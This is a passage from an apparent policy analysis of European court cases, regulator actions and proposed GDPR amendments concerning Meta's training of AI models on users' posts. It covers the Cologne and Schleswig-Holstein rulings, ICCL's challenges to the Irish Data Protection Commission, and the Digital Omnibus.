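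This is the weakest part of the ruling. Declan can search for his own name and complain about what he finds, but he cannot search Meta's training collection. A search engine can also remove a result completely, whereas the court acknowledged that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent.

The court's main argument was that a literal reading of Article 9 would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU, because large collections inevitably contain sensitive data and removing all of it is not feasible. The judges added that the legislators knew about such training when they passed the AI Act and would have created an exception if they had thought one necessary. But the legislators may equally have meant to leave the ban in place. The court had noted earlier that the AI Act in principle does not affect the GDPR, and the Act does contain an exception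 for using sensitive data in certain high-risk systems.

Pesch called this part of the judgment the "most irritating", because the GDPR does not allow companies to use special category data on the basis of legitimate interest. Other German academics are more sympathetic to the result. The court cited a commentary by Andreas Jaspers, Rolf Schwartmann and Robin Mühlenbeck that criticises broad readings of Article 9, and noted that many writers would exempt companies that are not trying to obtain sensitive information. It acknowledged that the CJEU had rejected that exemption in earlier cases, but distinguished them because they concerned targeted advertising and online pharmacy orders. The judges left open whether to refer the question to the CJEU in full proceedings.

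### The Digital Markets Act and the hearing

The Digital Markets Act forbids Meta to combine personal data from Facebook and Instagram unless users consent. Meta planned to put data from both into one training collection. The Cologne court decided that this was not "combining", which it took to mean deliberately linking data about the same person, as in an advertising profile. Under that definition, putting a person's Facebook posts and Instagram photos in the same collection without connecting them would not count.

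Academics had disagreed about this before the case. The judges followed Lena Hornkohl's reading, which requires data about the same person, and acknowledged that Philipp Hacker and another author considered merging data for AI training a prohibited combination. The law's wording allows both readings, but its purpose supports Hacker's, because it is meant to stop very large platforms from exploiting a data advantage that competitors cannot match. Pesch thought the court had paid too little attention to the effect on competition, but added that probably nobody yet knew whether the training would affect the market much.

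Her account of the hearing raises further doubts. It relies on two people who attended, one from the consumer organisation's side. They told her that Meta cited an unpublished decision by the European Commission but refused to hand it over, and eventually emailed an excerpt of less than two pages. The judges suggested that Meta wait two or three months or begin with one platform. After reading the excerpt, they said the plan would clearly break the Digital Markets Act, but they ruled the opposite the next day.

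Pesch accepts that judges may change their minds after a hearing. She raised the possibility of political pressure, but offered no evidence for it beyond the sudden reversal and the procedural flaws. She also wondered why the DPC published its statement the night before the hearing. The approaching start of training is a simpler explanation for that timing.

Pesch's criticism of the evidence is stronger. The court accepted statements from a Meta product director as formal affirmations, which carry criminal penalties if false, but according to her sources the statements did not meet the formal requirements. She did not suggest that he had lied, but his statements helped persuade the court that the objection form worked. She also complained that the judges never mentioned Llama and seemed unaware that Meta was training a general-purpose model. That goes a little too far, because the judges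 recorded the Hamburg authority's point that Meta was developing independent models open to everyone.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) wrote that the court had "convincingly dismissed" the application. The ruling still has limited force, because the judges could not consult the Commission or refer questions to the CJEU in the time available, and they did not decide, after a full examination of the evidence, whether the training was lawful. PwC Deutschland's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* (2025) explains that no further appeal was possible in the interim case, but that Verbraucherzentrale NRW could still bring a main case. It does not appear to have done so.

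### Why Hamburg backed down

The Hamburg authority, which supervises Meta's German office, disclosed at the Cologne hearing that it had opened an urgent procedure under the GDPR. According to press reports cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta had until 26 May to respond, and the authority wanted to keep German users' data out of the training for at least three months.

Pesch's sources said the head of the authority had serious concerns about whether the training complied with the GDPR. He also abandoned his earlier view, helpful to Meta, that language models do not contain personal data. According to the judgment, he accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest but thought users could expect the training only from 27 May 2025, whereas the court put that date almost a year earlier.

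On 27 May, the day Meta began training, the authority dropped the procedure, citing the Cologne judgment and the need for a consistent European position. The judgment, in a dispute between Meta and a consumer organisation, did not oblige the authority to stop. Continuing would have meant opposing both a German court and the lead regulator, but the decisions it deferred to were provisional. The Cologne judges had been partly reassured that the DPC had not prohibited the training, and the DPC was still waiting for Meta's report.

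### Later cases

On 19 June 2025 a court in Amsterdam took a different approach, prohibiting Meta from using one user's data until it had decided his main case, according to Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)*. The court found the matter urgent because the use of his data would be irreversible, and considered it sufficiently clear that he did not consent. It did not decide whether Meta had broken the Digital Markets Act. The order placed little burden on Meta, which could leave out one person's posts far more easily than those of every user in Germany.

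SOMI, a Dutch foundation that represents consumers, brought the next German case. On 27 June it asked the higher regional court in Schleswig-Holstein for an interim order to stop the training, which had been running for a month. The court rejected the application on 12 August because SOMI had waited too long. German courts usually expect applicants to act within about a month of learning about a planned breach, and Meta had announced the training in mid-April.

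Pesch objected that important details, including the role of Llama, had become clear only at the Cologne hearing on 22 May. Even counting from then, SOMI took 36 days. Still, under the two German rulings, consumer groups that sue before training starts have to challenge safeguards that nobody has seen in operation, and groups that wait to see how the safeguards work may be too late for an interim order.

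Although the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court dismissed the case, some of its remarks were much less favourable to Meta than the Cologne judgment. It thought that the training very probably violated Article 9 where users had published sensitive information about people without accounts, and that Meta could not justify this by balancing interests. The judges also pointed out that, unlike with a search engine, not everyone can find out whether Meta has used their data. This undermines the comparison with search engines that the Cologne court had relied on.

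Meta had conceded that its model might reveal personal data about private individuals, though it called the probability extremely low. The Schleswig judges inferred that such data must be in the model and in the training collection. The inference about the model is not quite secure, because a model can make up a detail that happens to be true. But the conclusion about the training collection does not depend on that inference, and the Cologne court had also accepted that the collection would contain sensitive data about third parties. The two courts disagreed mainly about the law. Since the Schleswig judges had already found the application inadmissible, their remarks did not affect the outcome. Tar (2025) reported in *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case* that Meta denied breaking the GDPR and SOMI promised to continue.

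In February 2026 SOMI brought a collective action in Germany, seeking damages for users and better safeguards for adults and minors whose data Meta had used. According to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026), SOMI alleges violations of the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), and objects to the "addictive design" of Meta's chatbot. The case appears to be still pending as of December 2026. Since it isn't an application for an interim order, the court can examine the evidence in full and ask the CJEU whether people like Declan have to "activate" the ban on using their health data.

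## ICCL's challenge to the Irish regulator and to changes in the law, 2024 to 2026

### ICCL's own work on AI

noyb, Verbraucherzentrale NRW and SOMI brought the complaints and lawsuits over Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' posts. ICCL does not appear to have published a statement, letter or complaint about the plan, or to have said publicly whether it thinks an opt-out is enough or whether Meta may rely on legitimate interest. noyb had already complained to the DPC, so a further complaint to the same regulator would probably have added little.

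ICCL worked on other questions about AI. For the period up to mid-2025, its *Digital Rights* page lists submissions on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on the practices that the AI Act prohibits, and criticism of the European Parliament's own use of generative AI. ICCL also urged Ireland to designate the regulators who would enforce those prohibitions. It wrote to Meta, TikTok and YouTube in August 2026, but to ask whether they would make changes to counter addiction and mental health problems among teenagers, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Council asks social media giants if they will implement teenage safety measures*.

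Some of ICCL's contact with the DPC was private. On Lobbying.ie, Ireland's lobbying register, ICCL declared a July 2025 letter to commissioners Dale Sunderland and Des Hogan and a meeting with Hogan on 30 July. In a second return, it declared a message to Hogan on 31 July and emails that month to two ministers, one of them responsible for AI. Meta had by then been training AI on Europeans' data for two months, but the dates alone don't show that anyone discussed the training.

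*AI: Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision* (2025), by Kris Shrishak of Enforce, surveys techniques companies can use to honour people's GDPR rights in AI systems. Shrishak wrote it as an outside contractor, for a project the German federal data protection authority had requested. He finished it in March 2024, when Meta first told the DPC about its plan, and the EDPB published it in January 2025, a few weeks after its own opinion on AI models. The EDPB notes that Shrishak's views are not necessarily its own, and they are not an ICCL position either.

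Whether a company can remove someone's data from a model at a reasonable cost depends partly on choices it makes before training. Researchers have proposed splitting the training data into portions and training a separate component on each. If Aoife then asked for erasure, the company would retrain only the component trained on her post. This method suits small models better than large language models, which companies usually train as a single unit on all the data.

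### The General Court's ruling against the DPC

ICCL has contributed to the dispute mainly by arguing that the DPC does not enforce the law against Meta. This argument gained support in January 2025 from the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts.

The case grew out of complaints that noyb made in 2018 about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In December 2022 the EDPB told the DPC to investigate further, including whether Meta was using special category data. The DPC asked the court to annul these instructions, arguing that the EDPB had no power to give them. The court dismissed the DPC's case. ICCL said the decision "repudiates" the DPC's posture.

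The DPC had a respectable legal argument, because the GDPR protects the independence of national authorities and does not explicitly allow the EDPB to order a new investigation. But ICCL could fairly point out that Meta's lead regulator had spent about two years resisting an instruction to examine Meta's use of intimate data.

The ruling is of limited use against AI training because the DPC dealt with Meta's training through talks and recommendations rather than a formal inquiry. The DPC normally prepares a draft decision only after such an inquiry, so the other authorities had no draft to object to and the EDPB had no dispute to settle. The other authorities could still have used the urgency procedure, as the Hamburg authority briefly did.

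ICCL has also condemned a gag order against a whistleblower who, in its words, had exposed a secret "lapdog" deal between Ireland and Meta over the GDPR. The allegation is serious, but it rests on one former insider's account of events before Hogan and Sunderland became commissioners.

### The Sweeney appointment

In September 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney as the third data protection commissioner, for five years from 13 October, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan announces appointment of a third commissioner for data protection*. Sweeney worked at Meta until 2021, first lobbying for Facebook in Ireland and later leading WhatsApp's public policy across Europe, Africa and the Middle East.

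ICCL complained to the European Commission on 28 October. The complaint focused on the selection process and argued that EU law requires data protection authorities to be "above any suspicion of partiality", as The Irish Times reported in *ICCL submits complaint to European Commission over appointment of Niamh Sweeney* (2025). ICCL's main example was the five-member selection panel, according to Digital Watch's *Former Meta lobbyist's appointment to Irish data watchdog triggers conflict-of-interest complaint*. ICCL said the panel's only member with data protection expertise was Leo Moore, a lawyer whose clients include large technology and social media companies. More than 40 civil society groups had already asked the Commission to review the DPC's independence, as CADE reported in *Civil society groups question independence of Ireland's data protection commission*.

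The Irish Department of Justice replied that it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*. Sweeney called scrutiny appropriate and pointed to her legal duties, including those under Ireland's ethics and lobbying laws. She added that on her first day the three commissioners had discussed how the appointment might look, IAPP reported in *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*.

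A Commission spokesman told RTÉ that the Commission was "not empowered to take action" on such appointments. ICCL later told journalists that, according to a Commission letter of 19 November, the Commission had asked the Irish government for more information about Sweeney. RTÉ reported that ICCL then corrected this, because the letter concerned a different ICCL complaint about another EU law.

ICCL has a good point about appearances. Someone in Lyon whose complaint about Meta goes to Dublin has reason to be uneasy if one of the three people in charge there is a former Meta lobbyist. But Sweeney's appointment cannot explain how the DPC had handled the AI training until then, because she joined sixteen months after the pause and almost five months after the DPC let Meta go ahead. The first important step after she joined was the assessment of the report Meta was due to give the DPC that October.

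### The DPC's defence of supervision

In his foreword to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Data Protection Commission (DPC), Hogan, who chairs the DPC, responded to the claim that regulation stifles innovation. He wrote that regulation and innovation "can and must co-exist", and that the DPC had continued to regulate how large technology companies train generative AI.

The DPC has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, which is evidence against the view that it is subservient to the companies it regulates. However, a few very large fines make up most of that total. In 2025, a single fine against TikTok accounted for €530 million of the €530.8 million imposed. ICCL's complaint is mostly about the cases the DPC does not finish, so the total only partly answers it.

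Most of the DPC's work on AI involves no fines. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September 2026, describes this work as voluntary supervision, distinct from formal inquiries. A company describes a planned product, the DPC's staff study its risk assessments and recommend changes, and the company usually makes them before launch. Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way, from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026). Linkomies reported in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies, and generative AI for 79 per cent of that quarter.

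The DPC named legitimate interest and transparency as critical areas of its work on AI training. A commissioner had said in April 2026 that the DPC can review whether companies apply the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). So the DPC accepts legitimate interest as a possible legal basis and checks each company's argument for it.

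The DPC is stricter about notice. Transparency issues came up in 72 per cent of its supervision decisions, and it has told companies that explaining themselves afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. It also warned against notices that are hard to find or tied to features people don't use. Meta's 2025 notifications do fairly well by this standard, at least for account holders like Aoife.

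The best argument for supervision is that it can work quickly. The DPC got Meta to delay its plan within days of the complaints in 2024, whereas the 2018 complaints were still producing litigation in 2025. The disadvantage is that outsiders see very little of it. As of December 2026, neither Meta nor the DPC appears to have published the report on Meta's safeguards due in October 2025, or any assessment of it, so outsiders can't tell how many names, diagnoses or children's photographs got past Meta's filters. The DPC used the same approach with LinkedIn in November 2025, when it accepted an opt-out and asked for a report within five months, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025).

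In spring 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train generative AI. Meta had consulted the DPC before it started training, which may explain why the DPC handled its case less formally. But if consultation generally spares a company an inquiry, the largest companies can train for years without any regulator deciding whether they are acting lawfully. This would be the strongest form of ICCL's criticism in the AI dispute, although ICCL does not seem to have made it about Meta's training.

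The Data Protection Commission (DPC) took a firmer line on 4 December 2026. Several companies had planned to train on private messages that their AI agents could reach when users connected their email or messaging accounts. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), the DPC announced that the companies had promised not to, and said that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR". It stressed that the people on the other end of a conversation probably don't know that an agent is reading it. Several companies also gave commitments on special category data, which the DPC told them they may not use for training unless they comply fully with the GDPR.

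This is much clearer than the DPC's statement of May 2025 on Meta, and it takes people in Declan's position seriously. It also suggests that the DPC can reach a definite legal view through supervision when it wants to. But the DPC did not name the companies, so it is impossible to tell whether Meta was among them, and it relied on promises that the DPC itself will have to police. For everything else, including public posts, it reminded people that they can opt out.

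### Could a class action reach AI training?

ICCL has permission to bring a class action against Microsoft under the Irish law that implements the Collective Redress Directive. Such actions let it take a company to court without going through the DPC. The permission does not mean that Microsoft broke the law.

ICCL could in principle use the same route to challenge AI training. noyb threatened Meta with legal action under the same directive in 2025, and Irish courts would have jurisdiction over Meta. ICCL could ask for an order to stop the training without first signing up individual users, but it would need people to join the case to seek compensation.

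The obstacles are mostly practical. Irish law generally prohibits outside investors from funding other people's lawsuits, so ICCL would have to carry much of the cost and risk of a case against one of the richest companies in the world. It would also need to know what Meta put into its training data. Its 2022 argument about Meta's internal data systems would help with this, because a court can order a company to disclose documents that the DPC has seen but not published. ICCL has not announced such a case. If it wins against Microsoft, other groups will at least know that an Irish court can decide a large data protection case without waiting for the DPC.

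### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, while these disputes continued, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One new provision, Article 88c, would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

Companies would still have to pass the legitimate interest test and would also have to give people an unconditional right to object, as William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) explains. Aoife could object without giving the personal grounds that Article 21 now requires, and the company could not override her objection.

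This might not change much for her. In October 2026 Meta updated its terms for business accounts, and angry users looked for ways to keep their content out of its AI. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reports that two people described a form that asked why they were objecting, and that Meta approved their objections by email. An unconditional right should at least remove that question, though it would do little for Declan.

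WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* also describes a Commission proposal for an exception to Article 9's ban on using special category data that would cover AI training under certain conditions. A company would have to try to keep such data out and delete any it found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, the company would have to stop the data from appearing in the model's output. The exception would give Meta by legislation roughly what the Cologne court gave it through the comparison with search engines. It matters more than the clause on legitimate interest because Meta's legal position is weakest on Article 9.

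Supporters of the legitimate interest clause mainly want legal certainty. The Brussels think tank CERRE argued in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that the clause would remove doubts that have held back European AI developers. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association that counts Meta among its members, welcomed the clause in its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) but asked for more certainty.

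Schrems called the package the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years, according to Linklaters' *The EU Digital Omnibuses AI and the Amish*. In September 2026 he warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). His warning overstates the proposed text, which keeps the balancing test and strengthens the right to object. It is more convincing as a prediction of what would happen in practice, because most people never object and companies do the balancing themselves.

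EDRi (2026) was more measured about this clause. It accepted that legitimate interest can be a valid basis when a company applies the three-step test correctly, but was wary of a special provision linking legitimate interest to large-scale model development. Companies and courts might treat such a provision as having settled the balance in advance.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the clause. In their joint opinion of February 2026, summarised in the briefing *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they said that if legislators kept it, the rules on the balancing assessment and the right to object should be clearer and there should be more transparency. They have a good case, since the EDPB had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest could be a basis. IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments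 to GDPR to facilitate AI training* likewise found that European authorities broadly agreed companies can train on their own users' content with suitable safeguards and an opt-out.

By spring, member state governments were moving in the same direction. On 21 May 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired their negotiations in the Council, circulated a compromise text that deleted the legitimate interest clause, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). If the deletion stands, companies could still rely on legitimate interest under the existing rules, but people would not gain the unconditional right to object that the clause would have given them.

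Ireland took over the chair in July. The changes to the GDPR do not appear to have become law by December 2026.
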